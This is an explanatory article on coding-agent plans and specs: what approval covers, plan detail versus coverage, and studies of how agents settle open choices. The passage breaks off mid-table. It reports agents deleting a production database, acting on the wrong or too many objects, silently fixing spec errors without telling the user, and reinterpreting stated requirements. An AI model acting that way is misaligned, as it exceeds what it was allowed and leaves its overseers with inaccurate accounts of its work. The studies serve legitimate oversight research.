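# How Detailed a Coding Agent's Plan Should Be, and What the Agent Decides After Approval

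## What approving a plan settles and what it leaves to the agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository (the folder that holds a software project and its history) over many steps, with little human input. Widely known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Before editing anything, the agent can write a plan that proposes what it will do for one task. A person can ask for changes or approve the plan, and after approval the agent writes the code. A specification, or spec, serves a similar purpose on a larger scale. It states what the software must do and sometimes how to build it.

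A plan is almost always shorter than the code written from it, so the agent decides the details the plan leaves out. Many of these are trivial, such as the name of a function, but some determine who can get into a customer's account. Anyone who writes, approves or judges a plan therefore needs to know what an approval covers.

### From request to finished change

Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend together: the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result. To fix failing tests, it might run them, read the error output, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. The agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, and one request can lead to dozens of steps. Many choices therefore come up only during the work, such as when the agent opens a folder and finds two ways of sending mail where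 the plan assumed one.

In plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. Claude Code blocks edits to the source until a person approves the plan, except in sessions where the user can bypass permission checks. The person can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. They can also edit the plan in a text editor first.

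Both forms of approval accept the same text, but the person sees much more of the work with manual approval. Every edit then appears on the screen before it takes effect, so an attentive reader could catch an odd choice. In auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the person's place. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unrecognised infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile content the agent has read. Its list of blocked actions includes production deployments, force pushes and mass deletions in cloud storage. It does not look for ordinary product choices, such as how long a link stays valid. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode, so a person who wants a plan to approve has to ask for one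 or change the settings.

When the agent finishes, the person receives a diff, the list of lines that the agent added, changed or removed, usually with a closing message and some test results. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, treats the plan and the diff as two checkpoints. Before the edits, the person decides whether this is the right change to make, and before accepting the diff, whether the change did what it should. According to the slides, the first check usually fails because people skim a plan that reads as confident, and the second because they accept the diff if they liked the plan. For choices the plan left out, the second failure is more serious, because it extends the person's approval to things the plan never contained.

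Even a careful reader of the diff sees only the option the agent took, not the alternatives. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, raises the case of an agent that picks a default while the diff shows only code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some actions leave no trace in the code at all. A command that alters a shared database would be one. The reader may also not understand the code well. A developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) called their own understanding of agent-written code "very surface level". The agent, in turn, may lose the planning conversation. Claude Code has an optional setting that lets the person approve a plan and clear the planning context in one step, after which anything the person said during planning that isn't in the plan no longer guides the agent.

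### Open decisions, consequential decisions and coverage

An open decision is a design or implementation choice that the approved plan does not settle, so the agent makes it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* observes that "the agent decided" sounds intentional, although "agent" in software engineering is a technical term without that philosophical meaning. Here, "decision" implies nothing about a mind and means only that several options would have met the request and the code uses one of them.

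A consequential decision is one that changes behaviour, security, data, cost or later work enough that the person responsible would want a say. Which decisions qualify depends on the person and the situation. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said of demo code whose design did not matter, "I'm okay with letting the agent just run wild." Hardly any decision about that code is consequential, but many would be if the same feature were part of a bank's website.

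Coverage is the share of a task's consequential decisions that the approved plan settles:

coverage = consequential decisions the plan settles ÷ all consequential decisions in the task

The denominator of this fraction is an estimate outside a constructed example, because nobody has a complete list of a real task's consequential decisions before the work begins. Coverage also measures only whether the plan states a decision, not whether the decision is good. A plan that sets a reset link to last thirty days makes a bad choice, but the decision still counts as covered, and the person at least had the chance to object.

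A person can approve a plan without having made every decision in it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a programmer, Nikos, who asks an agent to add access rules to a website for reviewing conference papers. The agent returns a long plan, and one sentence in it proposes hiding reviewers' names from authors. Nikos accepts the plan unchanged. He does not notice that the agent has chosen single-blind review, in which reviewers still see who wrote the paper, or that there was a choice to make.

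### Ten decisions in a password reset

To reset a forgotten password by email, a user enters an email address. The server generates a reset token, a long random string, and emails a link that contains it. Anyone who opens the link can set a new password. Building this feature involves at least ten decisions.

| | Decision | Plausible options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link lifetime | 30 minutes; a day; no limit | How long an old email can open the account |
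| 2 | Single use | The link works once; it works until it expires | Whether someone can reuse a link from the browser history |
| 3 | Reply for an unknown address | The same reply for every address; "no such account" | Whether strangers can find out who has an account |
| 4 | Request limit | None; a few per hour | Whether strangers can flood a mailbox |
| 5 | Storage of reset tokens | As they are; hashed, meaning in a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse | Whether a stolen copy of the database opens accounts |
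| 6 | Old sessions | They stay logged in; the reset ends them | Whether an intruder who is already inside stays there |
| 7 | Mail library | A new one; the one the project already uses | Licences, security exposure and upkeep |
| 8 | Table layout | A separate table; extra columns in the users table | How tidy the database is |
| 9 | File placement | A new file; an existing one | Where the next developer looks |
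| 10 | Function names | Any | How the code reads |

The first seven are consequential and the last three are not. Table layout is the hardest to classify, because changing a database later can take a lot of work. But reset tokens are short-lived, and a team can rebuild the token table without losing anything of value.

The mail library is the only one of the seven that no user will ever notice. It still deserves human input because, as Lulla and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, every external library brings licence obligations, adds attack surface and needs maintenance for as long as the project uses it. A new library is also easy to miss. In the paper's example, an agent asked for authentication imports or installs a password library without mentioning it in its reply. A team that does not review code changes systematically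 may learn of the addition only from a security audit or a licence scan. The paper is the protocol for an experiment that had not yet been run, so it gives no figure for how often this happens.

### Four levels of detail

A goal-only plan names just the result, such as "add password reset by email". Approving it settles that the feature will be built and that the reset link will be sent by email, but leaves all ten decisions open.

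Behaviour requirements state what the software must do but not how. For example, "A reset link stops working after 30 minutes" is a behaviour requirement. An acceptance criterion turns it into a concrete check, which is to request a link, wait 31 minutes, open it and expect an error. Behaviour requirements settle decisions 1 to 6. The storage of reset tokens is a borderline case because hashing is a technique. It counts as a behaviour requirement if the plan states it as a testable property, namely that a copy of the database contains nothing that opens an account.

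Design-level statements specify components, data structures and libraries, so they settle the mail library and the table layout. Code-level steps specify files, functions and the order of the edits, so they settle file placement and function names. Statements at both levels are implementation details, meaning that they fix how the agent will build the software.

A plan that is detailed at one level does not necessarily cover the levels below it. An agent can write a plan full of file and function names without a single behaviour requirement, and a person can write strict requirements without naming one file. Anthropic advises users to "delegate, don't dictate", which means giving context and direction and trusting the agent with the details. The page's examples of such details are which files to read and which commands to run, and a user gives up little by leaving those to the agent. The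 advice does not make clear whether the lifetime of a reset link also counts as a detail.

Settling one decision can also open others. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to build three versions of a customer-service chatbot, varying only the prompt. A prompt to answer questions from a list of common ones produced 141 lines of code in 2 files. A prompt that required answers in a fixed, validated data format produced 472 lines in 4 files, including a retry handler and a fallback generator that the prompt had not mentioned. A prompt that gave the chatbot three tools produced 827 lines in 6 files, including a small database. The paper presents this as an illustration, not proof, and some growth in size is expected because the prompts specified different capabilities. But each new requirement also added parts that nobody had named, and those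 parts involve further choices. A limit on reset requests, for example, needs somewhere to store the count.

### Four plans for the same feature

Plan A is one line: "Add password reset by email."

Plan B has steps, files and names:

1. Add a table `password_resets` with the columns `id`, `user_id`, `token` and `created_at`.
2. Create `services/password_reset.py` with the functions `create_reset` and `complete_reset`.
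3. Add the two web addresses for the feature to `routes/auth.py`.
4. Send the email through the project's existing mail library.
5. Add the two forms, and put tests in `tests/test_password_reset.py`.

Plan C has six rules and no file names:

- A reset link works for 30 minutes.
- It works once.
- The reply is the same whether or not the address has an account.
- Each address can request three links an hour.
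- The database holds only hashes of reset tokens.
- A successful reset ends every open session of the account.

Plan D is plan B and plan C together.

| Plan | Decisions it settles | Share of all ten | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| B | 7 to 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| C | 1 to 6 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| D | 1 to 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 (100%) |

Approving plan B settles only one consequential decision, the choice of mail library, and leaves the other six to the agent. For example, its first step mentions the token column but doesn't specify whether the column stores the reset token itself or a hash of it. The plan still looks careful, because a reviewer can check every step against the repository, confirm that the files exist and the names follow the project's conventions, and find nothing to correct.

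A quick trial of the finished feature would not expose the gap, because the email arrives, the link opens and the new password works whether the link expires in half an hour or never. If the agent happens to choose well on all six, plan B does no harm, but approving it did nothing to ensure good choices.

Plan C is about as long as plan B but covers six times as many consequential decisions. The only one it misses is the choice of mail library, which a list of behaviour rules can easily omit because the choice has no visible effect on behaviour. Plan D covers that choice by adding all of plan B, but three of the four decisions this adds don't increase coverage. Detail and coverage are therefore separate properties, and a reviewer who judges a plan by how specific it sounds is measuring detail when they should be measuring coverage.

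### Who decides in real sessions

The largest body of data on this division of labour comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed every meaningful decision, and classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, in which language, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

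The structure of the sessions fits that split. A typical session has about four exchanges, and Claude takes around ten actions per prompt. It took about 16 in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Sessions that the model rated as expert had about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices, so long unattended stretches are not simply a habit of careless users.

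Anthropic states some of the limits itself. The analysis leaves out automated runs and use through other companies' editors. All the classifications come from a model's reading of the transcript, and the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check. The sample also covers interactive sessions in general, whether or not anyone approved a plan.

The analysis has a more basic limit as evidence of what an approval settles, because it counts decisions without weighing their importance. A new mail library would probably count as execution, just as a function name would, and so might the hashing of reset tokens. Suppose a person approves plan A, and the classifier files the request itself under planning and everything else under execution. That person has 100% of the planning decisions and a coverage of zero. The count also doesn't distinguish someone who knowingly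 left the link lifetime to the agent from someone who never thought of it. The classifier may even miss a default that nobody discussed, since it appears in the transcript only as a number in a line of code.

Kasibatla and colleagues tested more directly what people know about their own software. They asked 14 programmers, six of them professional engineers, to add open-ended features to a small conference website, with 25 minutes for each task. Each participant used Claude Code for one task and the researchers' own tool for the other. Afterwards, without access to the code, participants described the rules they believed it enforced, such as who could see which parts of a paper, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. After work with Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules participants described did not match the code, and participants left out an average of 2.6 rules that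 the code contained. In one of the study's mismatches, a participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper itself.

The study is small, the researchers deliberately chose tasks that required many decisions, and participants answering from memory will have forgotten some things they once knew. The study also does not distinguish rules missing from the plan from rules that participants skimmed. Both may have played a part for some participants. One of them, answering the questionnaire after a task with Claude Code, began to list the combinations of role and paper status that the access rules had to handle, and concluded, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

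## How detailed plans and specifications are in practice

How much a plan settles depends a good deal on the tool, because each maker sets its own standard for a finished plan. The same request may well produce a longer plan to approve in Codex than in Claude Code, with more of the choices already made.

### What the makers ask for

Anthropic sets no fixed format for plans. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, examined the instructions that Claude Code adds in plan mode and found that they open with the ban on edits rather than a list of what the plan must contain. Anthropic's best-practices guide tells users to ask for a "detailed implementation plan". It gives more detail about specs for larger features, saying that the most useful ones name the files and interfaces involved, state what is out of scope and end with a check that proves the whole feature works. It also advises skipping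 the plan when the user could describe the diff in one sentence.

According to Cursor's help page *Plan mode*, the plan is a file that the person reads, edits and approves by clicking Build. Cursor recommends Plan mode for complex features, changes across many files and architectural choices. It advises extra precision for larger changes but doesn't list the parts a plan must have.

OpenAI is much stricter with Codex. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, an early 2026 revision of the plan-mode instructions, requires a plan to be "decision complete, where the implementer does not need to make any decisions". The final plan must include the exact file paths, data structures, and names and signatures for functions and variables; step-by-step edits; test cases and the commands to run them; acceptance criteria tied to observable outcomes; and any assumptions the agent made. An earlier version let the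 agent finish with low-impact unknowns if the plan listed them, but the revision removed that exception. OpenAI may have changed the instructions since.

Only the finished code could literally meet this standard, because the body of every function involves choices that its name and signature don't settle. Still, aiming for it moves many decisions to before the approval. Codex also has to keep asking the user questions until the approach, data flow, edge cases, failure modes, rollout and migrations are clear. For the password reset, an agent working through that list would probably consider expired links and unknown email addresses, but nothing on the list obviously leads to the question of whether old sessions stay logged in.

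A decision-complete plan can also include decisions the user didn't make. If the user leaves a question unanswered, Codex uses its recommended option and records it in the plan as an assumption. The plan then covers that decision, but the assumption sits among exact file paths and function signatures, where a user could overlook it as easily as Nikos overlooked single-blind review.

For tasks that take Codex several hours, OpenAI asks for even more detail. A plan that follows OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* must contain all the knowledge and instructions a novice would need to succeed, and whoever works from it must revise it as they settle design decisions. At some point OpenAI also tried having Codex present a summary of three to five bullet points and wait for the user's approval before drafting the full plan, so that they agreed on a direction first. This feature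 may no longer be in the product.

Tools for spec-driven development, in which agents implement from specifications written beforehand, divide the text among several files. The best known are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared the documentation of these tools and found that all three describe what the software must do in one file and how to build it in another. The makers of Spec Kit and OpenSpec tell users to keep implementation detail out of the spec.

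| Tool | What the maker asks for | Where implementation detail goes | When a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A detailed plan in no fixed format | The plan | Before the agent edits the source |
| Cursor | An editable plan, more precise for larger changes | The plan | Before the agent starts building |
| Codex | A plan that leaves the implementer no decisions | The plan, down to names and signatures | Before implementation |
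| Spec Kit | A spec, a plan and a task list for each change | The plan file | The user starts each step |
| Kiro | Requirements, a design and a task list for each feature | The design file | Between phases |
| OpenSpec | A lasting spec for each part of the system, plus a proposal, specs, a design and tasks for each change | The design file | No approval required |

### A 60-word plan and a 1,300-word spec

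Anthropic's training course includes a sample of an approved plan. The lesson, Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, tells engineers to ask for a plan that says which files will change, in what order the work will happen and which tests will show that it succeeded. The sample is for a page where people can look up the status of their claims, and it takes about 60 words under four headings:

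- **Files that change:** a new status panel, the server code that supplies the status, and a test file, each with its path.
- **Order of work:** add the server code behind the existing login check, build the panel, and link it from the portal's menu.
- **Risks:** the claims system accepts only 50 requests per second, so the panel must cache, meaning that it keeps recent answers and reuses them.
- **Proof:** the test file covers the four claim states, and a screenshot matches the approved design.

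A reviewer could read this plan in half a minute and learn something useful, particularly about the request limit. But the line about caching settles one decision and leaves others open. The plan does not specify how long the panel may keep an answer, so someone might still read "under review" an hour after the company rejected their claim. It also does not specify whether each person's answers are stored separately, and a mistake there could show one customer another customer's claim. The existing login check ensures that visitors have an account, but it does not determine whether a husband may look up his wife's claim.

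Other documents may cover all of this. In Anthropic's course, the engineer gives Claude an approved spec before asking for the plan, and the sample's title refers to an earlier document that records the intent. How much a short plan covers therefore depends on the documents that accompany it, and someone who approves the plan without reading the spec cannot tell whether the spec sets the cache time or leaves it open.

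The course considers a plan finished when an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. This test helps catch plans that rely on something said in the chat, but it misses most open decisions. Two engineers could build the status panel from the sample plan, one with a ten-second cache and the other with a one-day cache, and both would have followed the plan. Anthropic also suggests asking which other options Claude decided against. That question is much better at revealing open decisions, although the sample plan has no heading for the answer.

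In Spec Kit, the same feature would produce at least three files. The limit on how out of date a claim status may be would go in the spec, because it is a behaviour requirement, and the cache used to meet it would go in the plan file. The task list would then break up the work. The median Spec Kit spec in the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined had 1,286 words, not counting the plan or the task list. That is more than 20 times the length of Anthropic's sample. Some of the length comes from the template, whose "(mandatory)" note was still in half of the Spec Kit specs.

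A sample written to fit on a lesson page is not typical of what Claude Code produces for real work. The comparison mainly shows that a person who has "approved the plan" may have agreed to 60 words or to several thousand.

### What people's specs contain

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google studied how closely practice follows the makers' advice. Between May and September 2026 they interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a spec tool and 13 of whom were users. They also analysed Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which were relevant to spec-driven development, and collected 470,795 spec files from public GitHub repositories. To remove most homework and abandoned experiments, they kept only the 36,890 files from 266 repositories with at least ten stars, an open-source licence and ten or more commits to their specs.

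The researchers had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, label a sample of 1,000 files. The model used only the text of each file to judge whether the file stated requirements and whether it stated implementation detail, and it had to copy out a passage as evidence for every label. The copied passages matched the source 98.3% of the time, so the model rarely invented its evidence, but it could still have chosen passages that didn't support its labels.

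Nearly every spec stated requirements, and 77.6% also contained implementation detail. The detail filled a section or more in 58.2% of all specs and only a line or two in 19.4%. Three quarters of the specs with implementation detail named classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. The model used a broad definition of implementation detail that included the choice of a database and the order of the tasks, but more than half of all specs named particular pieces of code.

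Users often put implementation detail in their specs, although most tool makers recommend against it. Six of the eight makers in the interviews kept it out of their own specs, and one of them advised deferring implementation "for as long as you can". Of the 13 users, seven included it routinely, four included it for some tasks, and two kept it out. The makers' written instructions don't seem to have much effect. Spec Kit's users are supposed to put such detail in the plan file, yet 88% of the Spec Kit specs had at least a section of it, as did 75% of Kiro's requirements files.

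Agents drafted the specs for nearly all the people interviewed, who supplied the intent and corrected the result. The 77.6% therefore largely reflects what agents put into specs and people left in, so it doesn't show that developers like to dictate code. Most of the tool users also read their specs only in part or had other agents review them, so some of the detail may have stayed in without anyone wanting it.

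Neither figure measures whether the specs covered the important requirements, because the model recorded only whether a spec contained any. A spec with one vague rule and forty file names would have counted as containing both kinds of content. Most of these specs may settle most of their consequential decisions, but the study can't show whether they do.

The sample is also dominated by one tool, OpenSpec, which accounts for 78.4% of the files. For several less common tools, most of the files come from a single repository. All the projects are public and fairly popular, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably keener on specs than the average developer.

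Many tasks never get a spec. An estimated 82% of the specs describe new features, and people commonly skipped the process for small changes, bug fixes and one-off scripts. Tool users who explained how they decided mostly cited the task's size or complexity, although some of the people interviewed, both makers and users, went by risk or uncertainty. Under a rule based on size, a small feature like the password reset could get only a one-line request, while a rule based on risk would call for a spec because a mistake can give an attacker access to someone's account.

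### Why implementation detail ends up in specs

One of the three explanations Agarwal and colleagues offer is that people add detail where they don't trust the agent or where it lacks information. One participant's team specifies the "how" only where it believes the agent has "very low capability". Another participant includes the error codes of the company's internal systems so that the agent understands how the parts connect. Better models will probably reduce the need to spell out a difficult algorithm, but they can't work out an internal error code that isn't in the repository.

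The researchers also suggest that separating "what" from "how" may be unrealistic. Requirements and architecture tend to develop together, and several participants found out what they wanted only as the software was being built. A spec written before the design may therefore be unable to separate requirements cleanly from implementation. The mail library from the password reset, for example, is an implementation detail, but a company with strict licensing rules would treat it as a requirement.

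The remaining explanation is the tool itself, since the share of specs with implementation sections varies a lot from one tool to another. In OpenSpec, 55% of the specs for changes still in progress had such sections, compared with 40% of those for completed changes. Some of the missing detail is presumably in OpenSpec's separate design file, but the researchers judged each document by itself and did not check. Headings also follow the templates closely. 87% of the specs made with Conductor, a tool for Google's Gemini command-line agent, have a section headed "acceptance criteria". A template can therefore save the reviewer some work by making the agent fill in a section it might otherwise have left out.

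The study found associations and did not test causes, so its data do not show which explanation matters most. Cutting the detail will hurt the result if the agent needs it, but if the detail is there because a template had room for it, most of it could go, and the spec would need fewer corrections when the code changes.

### The plans that people commit

Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of specs but almost no agent plans. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 GitHub repositories in May 2026 for plan files in the folders named after Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini. They found 85 files in 10 repositories. One repository, a Salesforce extension for the VS Code editor, held 66 of the files, and one developer contributed 67 of the 85.

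These plans average 876 words and range from 116 to 5,227, so even the shortest is about twice as long as Anthropic's sample. Sections on implementation steps appeared in 54 of the files, files and locations in 46, testing and validation in 40, and design constraints and decisions in only 21. The study had no separate category for behaviour requirements, although the testing sections sometimes included expected behaviour and success criteria. None of the plans was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring a design.

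Most of these files therefore resemble plan B for the password reset, with its steps and file names. That isn't necessarily a fault. The largest group, with 20 plans, was refactoring and migration, where the code changes but the behaviour should mostly stay the same. Only 12 plans were for new features. When a developer moves a project from one testing service to another, the main decisions may be which files to change and in what order. The same outline is riskier for a feature like the password reset, where nearly all the important decisions are about behaviour.

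People may plan often even though the search found few files. Cursor, for example, saves plans in the user's home directory, and they reach the project only if the user moves them there. The search left out Codex and general folders such as `docs/`, so it could have missed a team that followed Anthropic's advice to commit the approved plan as `plan.md`. It also missed any plans deleted before the search.

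The scarcity of committed plans limits what anyone can conclude about a typical plan. Only 19 files remain without the Salesforce extension. Implementation steps are still the most common kind of section in them, but testing sections are less common than those on architecture and build configuration. Committed plans may also differ from approved ones, because a repository doesn't record whether a person read, changed or used the plan. The public evidence on approved plans in ordinary work consists of the makers' instructions and, for the most part, one developer's habits.

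Abubakar and colleagues nevertheless propose a readiness check based on the three most common kinds of section. They consider a plan probably underspecified if it lacks implementation steps, files and locations, or testing information. This check may be reasonable for judging whether an agent can start work, but it gives the wrong answer for the password reset if used to judge what the person has decided. Plan B passes because it has steps, file names and a test file. Plan C fails because it names no files, although its coverage is far higher.

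## How agents settle the choices a plan leaves open

When a plan leaves a choice open, the agent usually picks an option without asking. A colleague asked to make a database query "fast" would probably ask how fast, and under what load. An agent may instead assume an answer and return code that looks finished, according to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), and by then it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer.

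Such a guess can be wrong, or it can differ from what the person would have picked. Deleting another customer's files is wrong on any reading of a request. Many teams would accept a reset link that lasts a day instead of 30 minutes, although the person responsible might still have objected. Most experiments on the subject score the finished code with tests the agent can't see, and a test rejects even a reasonable choice if the test's author expected a different one. Any failure rate therefore includes some acceptable guesses that didn't match.

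### What happens as detail disappears

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, varied the amount of detail directly. Each of the 51 tasks was to write one Python class, a piece of code that combines some data with the functions that work on it. The descriptions came in four levels:

- **L0:** a full description of every function, with worked examples, the behaviour in unusual cases and the data structures to use.
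- **L1:** the same text without the worked examples.
- **L2:** a simplified description without the unusual cases or the data structures, so that "add to the job_listings list" becomes "Publish positions".
- **L3:** only the functions' signatures, meaning their names and inputs.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every class in two set-ups. In the first, one agent wrote the whole class and could see its constructor, the lines that set up the data. In the second, two agents each wrote half of the functions without seeing the constructor or each other's code, and a script joined the halves. Chacón Sartori told one of these two agents to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look up values by name, so that their choices would conflict. In a separate run on 50 tasks, the single agent couldn't see the constructor either. The table shows the average share of tests that the code passed.

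| Level | One agent | One agent, constructor hidden | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, full description | 88.6% | 81.1% | 58.2% |
| L1, no worked examples | 77.8% | 63.5% | 43.0% |
| L2, no unusual cases or data structures | 66.0% | 54.8% | 36.5% |
| L3, signatures only | 55.8% | 44.8% | 24.6% |

The single agent's score fell by about 33 points between the fullest description and the barest, in three steps of similar size. The first drop is perhaps the most surprising, because L1 still describes the behaviour in words and lacks only the examples. Scores for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell in almost the same way.

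The two agents trailed the single agent by 30 to 35 points at every level, even with a full description. Part of the gap came from the hidden constructor. When both agents could see it, the gap at L0 shrank to about 18 points. Chacón Sartori attributes the remainder to dividing the work and says better text doesn't remove it. But in that run the two agents still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries, and the single agent had none, so the experiment can't show how far apart two agents without such instructions would have ended up.

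The full description did help when another agent was given both conflicting halves to repair. With the description, that agent's code passed 88.9% of the tests, as good as the single agent's. With only the signatures, its code passed 52.7%, and adding a report of where the halves conflicted did not change that. The agent could see that the halves disagreed, but not which data structure was right. This matters most when several agents carry out one plan at the same time, since the plan may be the only thing they share.

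The single agent is closer to the usual case of one agent working from an approved plan, and the column with the hidden constructor is closest, because there the agent had only text. That column falls from 81.1% to 44.8%, which is fairly good evidence that a model can't reliably reconstruct missing details from names alone. It is weaker evidence about plans, because the agents wrote a single class in one attempt, with no repository to explore and no tests to run. In a real project, an agent that opens the existing code will often find the name of the list that L2 leaves out.

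The scores also don't distinguish bad guesses from harmless ones. A class that stores its job listings in a dictionary might work and still fail the tests if they require another structure. In 13.7% of the L0 tasks, the two agents beat the single agent, apparently because one of them had to use a structure that happened to match the tests. The study tested nothing more detailed than a full description of each function, so it can't show whether a plan that dictates the code would do better.

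### Vague wording and unnamed targets

A wrong guess does more harm when the agent is running commands on a live system. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on operations work such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, each with 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The system and the correct action stay the same across a task's versions, but the instructions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how exactly they name its target, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one in production. The least exact versions refer to "the old one" or "the stale config" when several objects fit.

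The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. They also ran both models, and DeepSeek-v4, in OpenCode, another coding agent. Nobody approved individual commands. After each run, a script compared the system with its earlier state to see whether the agent had done the right thing, changed the wrong object, or acted more broadly than necessary. A run could both change the wrong object and act too broadly, so the rows in this table don't add up to 100%. The figures cover only runs in which the agent acted.

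| Instruction | Correct and no more | Wrong object | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object fully named | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Object least clear | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action fully stated | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |

Leaving the object unnamed did much more harm than describing the action vaguely. An agent can often work out a loosely worded intention if only one object could be meant, but if several could, it tends to choose a plausible one from the surrounding files. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on production systems.

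The paper's abstract reports that agents overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination of model and tool, but this range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those in which the agent stopped or asked, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. That is still high for commands that delete things. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent that was reportedly working on a test environment at a company called PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups.

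When several objects match and the command will delete one of them, an agent's choice is hard to justify, so the acceptable response is to ask the user. How often agents asked depended on both the model and the tool. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Ji and colleagues suspect that models ask more often in Codex because it gives them a dedicated way to ask the user questions, but they didn't test this.

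Asking more questions didn't make Codex safer. Codex-5.1-mini changed the wrong object in 24.3% of its runs in Codex and 20.3% in OpenCode, and it also completed fewer tasks correctly in Codex. Agents asked more as the object became less clear, since they could list the candidates and ask which one the user meant. The pattern was less regular when the intention was vague, and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked less at the vaguest level (49.6%) than at the one before it (63.1%). Agents may well be even less likely to ask about a rule that is missing altogether, such as what happens to old sessions after a password reset, because they have no candidates to list. UnderSpecBench contains no such case.

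The benchmark credits only one correct action per task, so it probably counts a few defensible alternatives as violations. Two of its three models are small, and stronger ones may be more careful. It also tests single commands, while a plan for new code can be incomplete in many more ways. The finding about objects should carry over to any plan step that removes or overwrites something. For example, if the step reads "remove the old reset code" and the repository holds two earlier attempts, the agent faces the same choice.

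Some ambiguous instructions have two reasonable readings. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code and Codex the same instructions for a data-analysis program. The instructions included a range of 7 to 50 for the signal-to-noise ratio. Codex took the range literally, while Claude Code read it more conservatively, which gave cleaner results but tested the program less thoroughly. Neither agent mentioned the ambiguity. The instructions also contained three clear errors. Codex reported them, but Claude Code corrected them without telling the user, who would have been left with a specification that didn't match the code.

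### Requirements the agent reinterprets

The range of 7 to 50 was in the text, and one of the agents still departed from its literal meaning. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied a related failure in which an agent had a correct option in view and chose another. They borrow "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on an option that is good enough. An agent satisfices on a requirement when three conditions hold:

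1. It considers an option that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
2. It commits to another option it has considered, which does not meet the requirement as stated.
3. It accepts that second option, because the option does meet the requirement on the agent's own premises.

The agent's premises include everything it has concluded while working, and at least one of them doesn't follow from the task description. That premise causes the failure. The text has already settled the requirement, so it isn't an open decision, but the agent decides it again in a different way.

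In Wang and Zhang's main example, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. When some fields fail to convert, the new feature should keep the ones that succeeded and record the failures. A `refine` function should then use new data to repair the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted.

The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, as the requirement specifies. But if the new data lacked one of those fields, the result would lose that field's original error. The agent preferred to keep the error, although the task didn't require this, so it merged all the original input with the new data instead. This let the new data overwrite fields that had converted correctly. The agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", taking "preserving"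 to mean that the fields would still be there. The code failed two of 69 tests, so the whole task counted as a failure.

In a later attempt, using a method described below, the same model found a solution that kept the original error and left the converted fields alone, which showed that the two aims were compatible.

Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types. The table shows how many times each type appeared in the reports of two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 113 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. The password-reset examples are invented.

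| Reason | How it could undo a rule in plan C | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can be read another way | "Ends every open session" becomes "ends it the next time the user logs in" | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases won't arise | The agent ends browser sessions but assumes nobody uses the mobile app | 22 | 95 |
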